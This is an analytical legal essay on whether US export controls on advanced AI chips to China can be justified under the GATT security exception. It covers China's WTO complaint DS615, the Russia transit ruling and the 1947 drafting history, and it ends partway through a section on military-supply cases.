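# The GATT security exception and the legality of AI chip export controls

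## The chip controls, China's complaint and the trade rules at stake

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the World Trade Organization's (WTO) core treaty on trade in goods, first agreed in 1947 and carried into the WTO in 1995. It limits how members may block or discriminate in trade, but Article XXI, the security exception, releases them from those limits when they act to protect their "essential security interests". Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). China complained to the WTO that December. The United States replied that the controls protect its national security and that the WTO cannot review them. No tribunal has yet ruled on either position.

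### The treaty rules

A WTO dispute starts with a request for consultations, a formal demand for talks. If the talks don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining member may ask for a panel of three people to hear the case. Either side can appeal the panel's report to the Appellate Body, but that court has had too few judges to take new cases since December 2019.

The complainant does not have to prove lost sales, because WTO rules presume harm once a member has broken an obligation (Jaffe 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). It can also challenge a law "as such", before any official has refused a licence, provided the law or a settled policy under it leads officials to break the treaty.

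Two GATT duties matter most for export controls. Article XI:1 forbids "prohibitions or restrictions" on imports and exports other than duties, taxes and charges, and it covers restrictions that work through quotas, "export licences or other measures". Trade lawyers call all of these quantitative restrictions, whether or not a number comes into it. Article I:1 contains the most-favoured-nation rule. If a member grants an advantage to goods bound for any country, it must grant the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods bound for every WTO member, and this extends to the rules and formalities of exporting. (Jaffe writes at one point that Article I outlaws most-favoured-nation treatment. That is a slip, since the article requires it.)

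Article XXI has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a member keep sensitive information to itself, and paragraph (c) covers action under the United Nations Charter, such as Security Council sanctions. The chip dispute turns on paragraph (b), under which nothing in GATT prevents a member "from taking any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A list of three grounds follows those opening words:

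- (i) action "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived";
- (ii) action "relating to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", and to traffic in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Chips are unrelated to fissionable materials, which leaves the military supply ground in (ii) and the emergency ground in (iii). How much the words "which it considers" leave to the member's own judgment is also disputed. Article XIV bis of the WTO's agreement on services (GATS) and Article 73 of its agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) contain near-identical exceptions.

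### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. The dispute began with its rule of 7 October 2022. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 note in the American Journal of International Law, BIS justified the rule by saying that advanced chips and supercomputers could help China speed up military planning and logistics, design and test weapons (including nuclear ones), and monitor its own citizens. The rule required licences for advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chip-making equipment. Americans also needed a licence for specific activities that support the production of certain chips in China.

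How strict a licensing system is depends on how officials treat applications. For these chips, BIS adopted a presumption of denial, meaning it rejects an application unless the exporter can show why it should be approved. BIS also keeps a separate Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals it considers a security concern, and exporters need a licence to send controlled items to anyone on it.

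The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips made outside the United States. A chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, for example, is covered if the company used certain US technology or software to make it. Since all high-end chips have some such connection to the United States, the journal note concludes that the 2022 rule aimed to keep China from using, making or developing any such chips, wherever they are made.

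BIS has changed the controls many times since. It strengthened the original restrictions in October 2023, and from 17 November exporters also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in a third country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that requirement in May 2026. In December 2024 BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules and began controlling certain high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors depend on. At the same time, it added 140 names to the Entity List, under China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

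Other changes loosened the controls or were not enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing scheme, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026.

The most important loosening came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The conditions are unusual for a security measure. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users,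 and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. BIS kept the presumption of denial for stronger chips and for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised its tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time.

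### China's case

China opened WTO dispute DS615 with a request for consultations dated 12 December 2022 (WTO, *Request for Consultations by China*, 2022). Its commerce ministry called the filing "a necessary way to address our concerns", according to the news report *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. As the controls changed, China issued a revised request in February 2023 and addenda on 19 September 2023 and 10 January 2025, each of which widened its complaint. In the last addendum, China objected that BIS presumes approval for licences to other countries.

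As Jaffe sets them out, the claims are these:

- **GATT Article I:1.** The United States applies worse export rules and formalities to products bound for China than to like products bound for other members.
- **GATT Article XI:1.** The controls restrict exports to China.
- **TRIMS Article 2** (from the agreement on trade-related investment measures). The controls are investment measures that breach GATT Article XI.
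- **TRIPS Article 28.** The controls stop patent owners from assigning or licensing their patents.
- **GATT Article X:1.** The United States told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the rule that required them.
- **GATT Article X:3.** The United States does not administer the controls in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way.
- **GATS Article VI.** The same complaint about the restrictions on what Americans may do, plus the lack of a prompt and impartial review of decisions.

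China's separate claims share an underlying accusation about motive, that the controls are a disguised restriction on trade which the security exceptions cannot excuse. As evidence, China quotes the American export control statute, which refers to maintaining US "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". It adds that the US control list has 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international agreements and resolutions.

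In its January 2023 reply, the United States agreed to consultations but called national security a political matter "not susceptible to review" in WTO dispute settlement and maintained that it may determine for itself what its security requires. It let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine and doubting Russia's trade interest. María Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, repeated the reservation about security in the letter admitting Taiwan.

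China could have asked for a panel after the 60 days, as the National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* explained in the week after the filing. Almost four years later, it does not appear to have done so. Jaffe wrote in April 2026 that the dispute had not gone before a panel, and no report of a request has surfaced since.

### Do the controls breach Article XI?

The exception matters only if the controls would otherwise break a rule. Jaffe calls it a "surprisingly close call" whether they breach Articles I and XI before any exception applies, even though Article XI:1 names export licences and so seems to cover BIS's export licensing system. The main reason is that no GATT or WTO tribunal has decided whether an export control imposed for security reasons violates either article. When Czechoslovakia complained of American export licensing in 1949, the other governments went straight to the security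 exception, and most scholars have since done the same.

Jaffe also develops a narrower reading of Article XI that the United States could put forward. The article was meant to move governments from quotas to tariffs, so "export licences" might refer only to licences that allocate a quota. In support, Jaffe cites *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a European Economic Community complaint about Japanese chip exports, and treats the Japanese licences as functionally a quota system.

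That ruling helps the United States less than Jaffe suggests. The panel found, in a passage a later panel quoted, that Japan took up to three months to issue licences for chip exports to countries other than the United States, which made the licensing "non-automatic" and therefore a restriction. This finding does not depend on a quota. The same panel also treated voluntary export restraints as "other measures", and if the term covers those, it is hard to see which non-tariff barriers it would exclude.

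A WTO panel turned the point about delay into a general rule in *India – Quantitative Restrictions* (1999). It held that discretionary or non-automatic licensing is by nature a restriction, because officials may refuse. The case concerned imports, but Article XI:1 covers imports and exports in the same terms, and the panel's report survived appeal. A presumption of denial is clearly a restriction under this rule, and so is the softer policy of January 2026, which BIS itself describes as "discretionary". That policy also caps shipments to China at half the American volume, which is close to a quota, so even the narrow reading of "export licences" might not exempt it.

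The best authority for the United States is a passage from *China – Raw Materials*, a case that the United States, the European Union and Mexico brought against Chinese export restrictions. The panel held in 2011 that a licence requirement does not automatically breach Article XI. It is lawful if it only implements a restriction justified by another provision, such as Article XXI, and adds no restriction of its own. China lost on the facts because its agencies could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents, which gave them undefined discretion to refuse licences. Jaffe sees a possible safe harbour for the United States in this reasoning, provided that BIS applies defined criteria.

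The passage has two weaknesses as a precedent. First, China appealed, and in *China – Measures Related to the Exportation of Various Raw Materials* (2012) the Appellate Body declared the licensing finding moot, along with others in the same group of claims, because the complainants had not presented those claims clearly enough in their panel requests. It did not decide whether the panel had been right about licences. A future panel may find the reasoning persuasive, but it has no adopted finding to rely on. Second, the safe harbour protects a licence only where Article XXI already justifies the underlying restriction, so the United States would first have to win on the security exception.

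The remaining evidence is thinner and points both ways. In *China – Rare Earths*, the complainants challenged China's export quotas under Article XI, but its minimum-capital and past-performance requirements for exporters under China's accession terms. Jaffe infers that they did not think Article XI reached licensing conditions unconnected with a quota. The complainants may have just chosen the easier claim, and the panel made no finding on the point. South Korea took the opposite view in its 2019 complaint against Japan, when it challenged export licences that involved no quota under Article XI. It withdrew the case in 2023 before any ruling.

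WTO practice provides stronger evidence. A 2012 decision of the Council for Trade in Goods requires members to notify "all" quantitative restrictions, including non-automatic licensing, and to name the provision that justifies each one. The WTO's guide lists Article XXI among those provisions. Listing it there only makes sense if a security control is a restriction under Article XI that then needs a justification. Jaffe knows of no step by the United States to notify the chip controls this way.

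A breach of Article XI therefore looks probable, and Jaffe gives too much weight to the absence of a ruling in calling the question a "close call". Governments have rarely litigated security controls because the security exception was available as a defence, so the absence of a ruling is weak evidence that the controls would be lawful without it. Article XI:2 has its own exceptions, including one for food shortages, but none for security.

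It is less clear whether Article XI:1 covers the foreign direct product rule, which restricts shipments of chips from Taiwan to China even if the chips never enter the United States. The article protects the export of any product "destined for the territory of any other contracting party" and does not specify where the shipment must begin. China can argue that this wording covers shipments from Taiwan. The United States can answer that the article covers only a member's restrictions on exports from its own territory. No panel seems to have considered the question.

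### Do they breach Article I?

China's argument under Article I is that the controls treat export destinations unequally. A chip that needs a licence for export to Shanghai can, in most cases, be exported to Hamburg without one. Where other destinations do require a licence, China alleges that BIS presumes approval, while for China it has presumed denial. Easier licensing is an "advantage" in the rules of exportation, and Article I does not let a member grant it for some members and withhold it from others.

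Jaffe considers this claim weaker than the Article XI claim and doubts that China could persuade a panel. International arrangements to deny strategic goods to particular countries are as old as GATT. Western governments set up COCOM in 1949, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed it in 1996. Jaffe argues that this history gives export controls a presumption of legitimacy. In the 1949 dispute, the United States asserted that Article I does not require uniform formalities for restrictions imposed for security reasons, but the record does not show whether it was interpreting Article I or making an early appeal to Article XXI. The delegates of Pakistan and Cuba held that Article XXI made it unnecessary to answer the Article I question.

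Jaffe also notes that the complainants in *Rare Earths* never invoked Article I, and infers that governments do not consider it suitable for challenging export controls. This inference is doubtful because the complaint was that China held back material from foreign buyers in general to benefit its own industry, whereas Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, concerns discrimination among foreign destinations. South Korea faced such discrimination when Japan withdrew bulk licences only for exports to Korea, and it invoked Article I.

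Only long practice and the lack of a ruling still support Jaffe's case, and both might make a panel cautious. But neither provides a reading of Article I's text under which differential licensing complies. Czechoslovakia made the point in 1949 that, under the text, a country that controls exports must apply the same formalities to all buyers.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close that route. BIS presented it as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) stresses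 that the new rule keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

Its central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the BIS measure of computing capacity, or roughly 750 H200 chips. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems like those used by online shops and social media.

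This is legally a control on goods. The licence attaches to the movement of a chip, so GATT applies, and under *India – Quantitative Restrictions* a discretionary licence is a restriction. But the Chinese customer loses computing time, which is a service. BIS had accepted that distinction for years. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud falls outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. Wiley's lawyers read the new rule as narrowing that position without wholly overturning it.

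The provision on existing data centres comes closest to regulating the service itself. Operators that already supply Chinese customers above the threshold and want to continue must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". These operators already have their chips, so the licence covers the business they do with them.

GATS is the natural agreement for a complaint about that provision, but it suits China poorly. Its most-favoured-nation rule, in Article II, protects the services and service suppliers of other members. A Chinese AI company that rents chips in Malaysia is a customer, while the supplier is the Malaysian data centre, so Malaysia may have the better claim. DS615 does not yet cover the provision, since China last amended its request in January 2025. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc,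 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry responded to the new rule by threatening countermeasures and calling for talks.

Another part of the rule applies only to goods and creates new potential complainants. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, all WTO members, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Sending an identical chip to Germany triggers no destination-based licence requirement, so each of the five could bring the same Article I claim as China, with the same support in the text. Article I contains no exception for diversion risk, so the United States would have to rely on Article XXI to justify the difference.

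The rule exempts chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Article I may not cover this inequality, because it compares destinations and not owners. The inequality would still give the five governments an obvious commercial grievance, and BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule may face import restrictions as well.

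## Who decides whether there is an emergency

The chip controls probably breach Article XI, so the United States needs the security exception. It first argues that no WTO panel may examine whether the exception applies, because Article XXI(b) is self-judging, meaning the state that invokes it decides whether the conditions are met.

Russia made the broadest claim that a government can decide for itself whether the security exception applies. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO dispute in which Ukraine challenged Russia's restrictions on goods crossing Russian territory, Russia argued that a panel has no jurisdiction once a member invokes the exception. The United States, a third party in the case, at first told the panel that it lacked authority to review the matter. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, in the sense that WTO members had set it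 up and referred Ukraine's complaint to it. But it called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security. In practice, under either argument, the panel would note that Russia had invoked Article XXI and stop.

The panel accepted neither. It held that a member judges for itself whether its action is necessary, and has wide but not unlimited freedom to define its essential security interests. But the panel decides whether one of the listed grounds exists.

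China, also a third party, argued that the panel could review Russia's plea. According to the extracts in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (2025) by Weiler, Arato and colleagues, it also urged "extreme caution" and referred to a member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. China's argument for review is consistent with its complaint about the chip controls, although the United States could cite the words "sole discretion" against it.

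### How far "which it considers" reaches

The fullest statement of the US position is *United States – Origin Marking Requirements* (2021), a brief that the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) filed in a later dispute over goods from Hong Kong. USTR reads everything in Article XXI(b) from "which it considers" to the end of each ground as one relative clause describing the action. On this reading, a member may act if it considers both that its action is necessary and that there is an emergency. USTR also argues that to "consider" something is to hold a view, and that a panel cannot replace a member's view on its own security with another. USTR concludes that the panel can properly find only that the member has invoked the exception.

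USTR draws further support from neighbouring provisions:

- Under Article XXI(a) a member may withhold sensitive information, so a panel might have no facts with which to test an emergency.
- Article XX, which contains GATT's general exceptions for purposes such as public morals and health, uses "necessary" without "it considers".
- One article of the WTO's dispute settlement rules applies where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that a condition holds. Article XXI(b) has no such second half.

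These comparisons show that "which it considers" gives a member real discretion, but they do not settle the disputed question of how much of the sentence that discretion covers.

The WTO panel answered the grammatical argument briefly. It agreed that the words could be read as the US reads them, but found that "which it considers" could also apply only to "necessary", or only to "necessary" and "essential security interests". It chose between these readings based on the "logical structure" of the provision. The three grounds limit the discretion that the opening words give a state, and they would make little sense as limits if that state also decided whether they were met.

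USTR objected that treaty interpretation starts from ordinary meaning, and that the panel had set ordinary meaning aside in three sentences, two of them containing only rhetorical questions. The panel's reasoning is thin here. But when a text allows several readings, an interpreter has to choose between them on some other basis, and the Spanish text of GATT is a problem for USTR's claim to have the only grammatical reading. The Spanish is as authentic as the English, and in it a comma and the word "relativas" ("relating") separate the opening words from the list. USTR conceded that the Spanish does not fully support its account of the English and French, and had to offer a different construction to reach the same result.

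The panel's argument from effect was stronger. Interpreters assume that every clause of a treaty has some effect. If the member alone decides whether there is an emergency, the list of grounds excludes nothing, and the drafters could have stopped after "essential security interests". USTR replied that the grounds still "guide" a member's decision, and that a panel does not gain the power to decide a question just because the question has an objective answer. Both points may be true, but on the US reading, deleting all three grounds would still not change the outcome of any dispute.

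Secrecy was also less of an obstacle in the Russian case than USTR's argument implies. Russia said it could not disclose certain information, and described its emergency as a "hypothetical" involving unrest in a neighbouring country, an uncontrolled border, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how close this was to reality, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph about Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine in a report Ukraine had written for the WTO. The panel accepted that this identified the emergency clearly enough, and found its evidence in public documents.

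### The 1947 drafting record

GATT's drafters took Article XXI from the draft charter of the International Trade Organization, which was never established. The first US draft, from 1946, put security in a single list of exceptions with health and public morals, did not contain the words "it considers", and let members take certain disputes over the security items to the International Court of Justice. In July 1947 the United States proposed new wording about what a member "may consider to be necessary", and later that month a drafting committee removed the special route to the Court.

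The WTO panel relied partly on a disagreement within the US delegation over that proposal. Some delegates wanted each member to judge for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether it related to a listed subject. Others feared that foreign governments would abuse this right, and one thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include it. The opponents won the vote. USTR has a good objection to this evidence. The delegation's papers were confidential, no other delegation had seen them, and the panel knew them only through a later scholar's account, so they cannot show what the parties agreed among themselves. USTR also disputes what the papers prove, because the drafters changed the wording again after the vote.

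The public drafting record is useful but mixed. On 24 July 1947 the Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was and worried about "a very big loophole". The US delegate answered that a general exception for security interests would "permit anything under the sun", so the drafters had tried to cover real security needs without sheltering ordinary protection of industry. The US delegate's example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War in late 1941, when it kept its exports and imports "under rigid control" because of the war in Europe. This is the closest parallel to the chip controls in the record, because it involved a country at peace restricting its exports for security.

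Other remarks at the same meeting support USTR's position. The chairman said the only efficient guarantee against abuse was the "atmosphere" inside the new organisation, which suggests that he expected political restraint rather than judges to prevent it. When Australia asked whether the dispute procedure would still apply, the US delegate replied that nobody could claim that a member acting under the security article was violating the charter, but that a country harmed by the action could seek redress. USTR takes this redress to mean a non-violation complaint, in which a member claims that a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it was entitled to expect.

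But the delegate was describing action "not in conflict with the terms" of the security article, which implies that some action could conflict with them but does not settle who would decide. The drafters clearly wanted limits, but the record does not show how they expected anyone to enforce them. The panel therefore went too far in finding that the record confirmed that panels could review a state's claim, and the case for review rests mainly on the argument from effect. Every later panel to face the question has also treated the listed grounds as reviewable.

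### Why Russia won

Russia won the case even though it lost the argument about review. The dispute followed the events of 2014, when Ukraine's government changed, Russia annexed Crimea and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. From January 2016, Russia barred road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan from crossing the shared border. The freight had to go through Belarus instead, with identification seals and registration cards. In July, Russia extended this to freight for Kyrgyzstan and banned the transit of some goods unless it granted an exemption. Ukraine also challenged 2014 restrictions on sending certain farm goods through Belarus. Russia relied on the emergency ground and did not defend any of these measures under the ordinary trade rules.

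The WTO panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, whether open or latent, "heightened tension or crisis", or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political and economic disputes do not qualify, however urgent, unless they give rise to military or defence interests or to interests in law and public order. The member must also have acted during the emergency, so the panel checked the date of each restriction. It found an emergency from 2014 onwards, citing other countries' sanctions on Russia and a 2016 resolution in which the UN General Assembly recognised an armed conflict. The panel considered responsibility for the situation irrelevant, so a state can invoke an emergency that it helped to cause.

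A member must then state its essential security interests in good faith. These concern the basic functions of a state, namely protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. A member may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further the situation is from armed conflict or a collapse of public order, the more specific the member's explanation must be. Russia had said very little, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" given the armed conflict in a neighbouring country.

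Last, the panel asked whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect the interests it had named. Ukraine had evidence that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to its new free trade area with the European Union. The panel called this "only a partial explanation", because Ukraine's turn towards the EU was itself part of the breakdown with Russia. The panel also found it irrelevant that some trade still crossed the border. The restrictions passed the test, and the panel left it to Russia to decide whether they were necessary. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

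This test is lenient once an emergency exists, so the hard part for a defendant is proving the emergency. A commercial motive did not defeat Russia's defence, and the panel never asked whether a milder measure would have worked.

### The US defeats of December 2022

The United States lost on that point in two sets of cases. The first concerned its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The Commerce Department had found that global excess production capacity was weakening industries needed for national defence. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and the panel reports in *US – Steel and Aluminium Products* came out on 9 December 2022. The panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in the gravity of its effect on international relations, and that global overcapacity did not meet that standard.

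*US – Origin Marking*, the case for which USTR had written its brief, followed on 21 December. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, President Trump determined that the territory was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment and declared the situation a threat to US national security. US customs officials then required goods from Hong Kong to be marked "China". The panel held that an emergency means a situation of the utmost gravity, in effect a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. It accepted that the United States and other governments were seriously concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but found that the situation did not meet this standard because most trade and much other cooperation continued.

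The United States appealed both sets of reports to the idle Appellate Body in January 2023, so the WTO has not adopted them. A 2020 report on a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia also remained unadopted. Unadopted reports have no legal status, but later panels may follow their reasoning. No panel report from 2025 or 2026 appears to have interpreted the exception. The 2019 report is still the only adopted report that defines an emergency.

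### Is there an emergency between the United States and China?

The 2019 definition suits the United States much better because it includes "heightened tension or crisis". In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan and held large exercises there after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. It also suspended several military communication channels with the United States. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States is the island's main arms supplier. The interests at stake are clearly military, and a panel could reasonably call the situation heightened tension, and perhaps latent armed conflict.

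Under the Hong Kong standard, the same facts probably fall short. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, five weeks after the chip rule, and a year later in California they agreed to restore military communications. Trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. Relations came closest to breaking down in April 2025, when each side raised tariffs on the other above 100%. But that was an economic conflict, and it ended in truces, including one that Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea that October. The steel standard is no easier to meet, because a rivalry in which summits and most trade continue does not affect international relations as a war does.

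The United States could answer that trade also continued between Russia and Ukraine. But the WTO panel made that point while applying the plausibility test, after it had found an emergency. It did not hold that continuing trade is irrelevant to whether an emergency exists.

Even the 2019 definition poses a problem for the United States. One dictionary meaning of "emergency" that the panel cited is a situation that "arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action". The missile launches of 2022 fit that description, but a military rivalry that both governments expect to last for decades does not. If such a rivalry counted, any two rival powers could suspend trade rules between them indefinitely. The United States would do better to rely on a particular crisis over Taiwan than on strategic competition in general.

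That choice would make dates important, because the exception covers action "taken in time of" an emergency. The October 2022 rule is the easiest to defend. The November 2026 remote access rule came after the truces, so defending it would require evidence of tension at that time. It is unclear whether the exception still covers a measure adopted during an emergency once the emergency ends.

The United States could also rely on the war in Ukraine, which was under way when BIS issued the first rule. USTR has argued that the text does not require the acting member to be involved in the war, and the American example from 1947 supports this. But under the 2019 ruling, the security interests must arise from the emergency. BIS's stated reasons for the controls all concern China, so the connection with Ukraine looks weak.

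If a panel did find an emergency over Taiwan, the United States should find the remaining tests easier to meet. It would have to explain its interests in more detail than Russia did, because the situation is further from armed conflict, but the military reasons BIS gave in 2022 already provide much of that detail. BIS's concern about surveillance inside China, however, fits poorly with a definition based on protecting one's own territory and people. Denying China advanced chips would plausibly slow the military uses BIS describes. China could cite the H200 policy's protection for American customers as evidence of commercial motives, but after the Russian case, that evidence alone would probably not be enough.

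## Whether AI chips count as military supply

The military supply ground applies in peacetime, so the United States could rely on it without proving an emergency over Taiwan or anywhere else. Summits and record trade figures would then matter much less. Jaffe considers it the more promising defence, partly because the panel in the Hong Kong marking case observed that the first two grounds, including this one, "do not speak to the magnitude or gravity of the situation", unlike the emergency ground. But the United States would have to connect the chips to a military. No panel had ruled on the limits of this ground when Jaffe wrote in April 2026, so it is unknown how close that connection must be.

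The United States would also have to invoke this ground explicitly. Svetlicinii and Su (2024) recount in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* that it at first named no ground in the Hong Kong case. When the panel required it to identify one, it said that its evidence related "most naturally" to the emergency ground. In the chip dispute, it has invoked Article XXI as a whole.

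### What the words require

The ground covers two kinds of traffic. The first is traffic in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", whoever the buyer is. The second is traffic in any other goods, but only if it is "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". If AI chips are implements of war, the United States does not have to prove anything about the buyer.

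AI chips are probably not "implements of war" under Article XXI(b)(ii). Ikeda (2023), in *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, defines implements of war as items designed for war or used mainly for it. A looser definition would include even soldiers' shoes, leaving nothing for the second half of the provision to add, since that half covers other goods traded to supply a military establishment. Svetlicinii and Su think the phrase might extend to materials and technology that help to make weapons. But AI chips can help to make almost anything, so this reading would also make the second half redundant. Commercial chips therefore have to qualify under the second half.

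"Traffic" there means trade, and the French and Spanish texts use their ordinary words for trade. "Relating to" is more demanding. Ikeda borrows its meaning from GATT's exception for conserving natural resources, where the same words require a measure to be "primarily aimed at" its goal. Under that case law, an incidental benefit is not enough, but the government need not prove that the measure worked. A panel infers the aim mainly from how the measure is designed. The security exception, unlike the conservation one, includes the words "which it considers", so a panel might be more lenient about security.

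The phrase "military establishment" had a specific meaning in the United States in 1947. That July, a US statute merged the armed services into a "National Military Establishment", which included a Munitions Board and a Research and Development Board. Svetlicinii and Su conclude that the term covers the wider defence apparatus as well as troops. It would therefore include a Chinese military laboratory but not a private AI company, even one whose products interest the army.

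The drafters added "directly or indirectly" as a compromise after an argument with Australia. In August 1947 Australia proposed to exempt restrictions that a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The US delegate objected that a country could restrict "almost anything in the world" on that basis, and Canada agreed. Australia then asked about iron ore that went to ordinary smelters but ended up with a foreign army. The US delegate answered that the clause covered such ore if the exporting member was "satisfied" that the transaction's purpose was to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately".

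The ore example also helps to show that it is enough for someone further along the supply chain to be obtaining the material for an army. The example wouldn't work otherwise, because the mining company sells for money and the smelter may not care who buys its steel. The French text supports this reading, because *destinés* ("intended") agrees grammatically with the goods and not with the trade. Innocent motives on the part of Nvidia or a Chinese distributor therefore don't defeat the defence.

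The military-supply ground still requires that someone intend the goods to supply a military. Ikeda excludes goods that reach a military "merely as a coincidental result", and Svetlicinii and Su add that the restricting state must have had its reasons for suspicion when it imposed the restriction. If a shopping company buys chips for its own website and an army unexpectedly acquires them second-hand years later, this ground does not cover the original sale.

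### Czechoslovakia's complaint of 1949

Governments have argued over this wording once before. In the late 1940s the United States licensed exports according to destination. An American official told Congress in January 1949 that shipments to Western Europe received licences "fairly freely" while those to Eastern Europe were "carefully restricted", according to the case summary in the WTO's *Article XXI*. Czechoslovakia complained that May, arguing that the exception concerns military establishments, whereas American officials were restricting anything that might add to a country's military potential. Its delegate, Zdenek Augenthaler, warned that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential" and that accepting that standard would cut deep into peacetime industry and research.

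The United States replied that its controls were "highly selective" and affected 200 of about 3,000 groups of goods. Officials looked at the product, the declared use and the recipient. In one case, an exporter had declared ball bearings as parts for farm machinery, but experts concluded from their size and precision that they were for aircraft or other military equipment. The United States said it did not want to refuse licences for peaceful uses. It would not name the goods it considered most strategic.

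On 8 June 1949 the member governments rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. India, Lebanon and Syria abstained, and two members were absent. The United States, whose conduct the complaint challenged, voted with the majority.

The decision is weaker evidence than its margin suggests, because the governments voted on whether the United States had failed to carry out its obligations and gave no joint interpretation of the military supply ground. The GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949) shows that their reasons differed. The British delegate said that every country "must have the last resort" on its own security, which is close to the self-judging view that later panels rejected. Pakistan voted against Czechoslovakia because the facts had not been proved, and Cuba also found no factual basis for the charge.

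The 1949 vote shows that most members tolerated peacetime licensing aimed at a rival bloc. But the American defence relied on the claim that officials let peaceful trade through. The October 2022 chip rule applied a presumption of denial to civilian buyers too, so the vote is a better precedent for the case-by-case review of January 2026 than for that rule.

### Three sales

Ikeda derives a three-factor test from the wording. A panel would ask (1) how likely the restricted goods are to reach a military, (2) how militarily sensitive they are and how far their use is limited to military purposes, and (3) whether military tension involves the restricting state. The state could show a lower likelihood under the first factor if the goods were highly sensitive, if their use were largely military, or if there were such tension. The panel would start from the state's own assessment of the likelihood,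 but would suspect a pretext if the objective likelihood were clearly low.

Svetlicinii and Su split the inquiry into two stages. A government needs only evidence of a possible military application to put a product on a control list, but to refuse a licence it needs grounds for believing that the particular shipment is likely to supply a military.

A chip built to military specification easily counts as military supply. Ikeda would class it as an implement of war, so the buyer's identity would not matter. Svetlicinii and Su do not find that classification in the text, but they accept that the second half of the provision covers products designated for military use. This does little to help the United States, because the chips in dispute are mostly commercial products.

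**A data-centre chip sold to a civilian cloud company** is a much harder case for the United States. Ikeda gives the example of refusing to ship semiconductors to a Netflix data centre, which would probably fail. AI chips have mainly commercial uses, which also counts against the United States. But Ikeda suggests that a high-level supercomputer might be sensitive enough to justify controls even where military use is unlikely, and companies build supercomputers from thousands of these chips. The tension over Taiwan also helps the United States.

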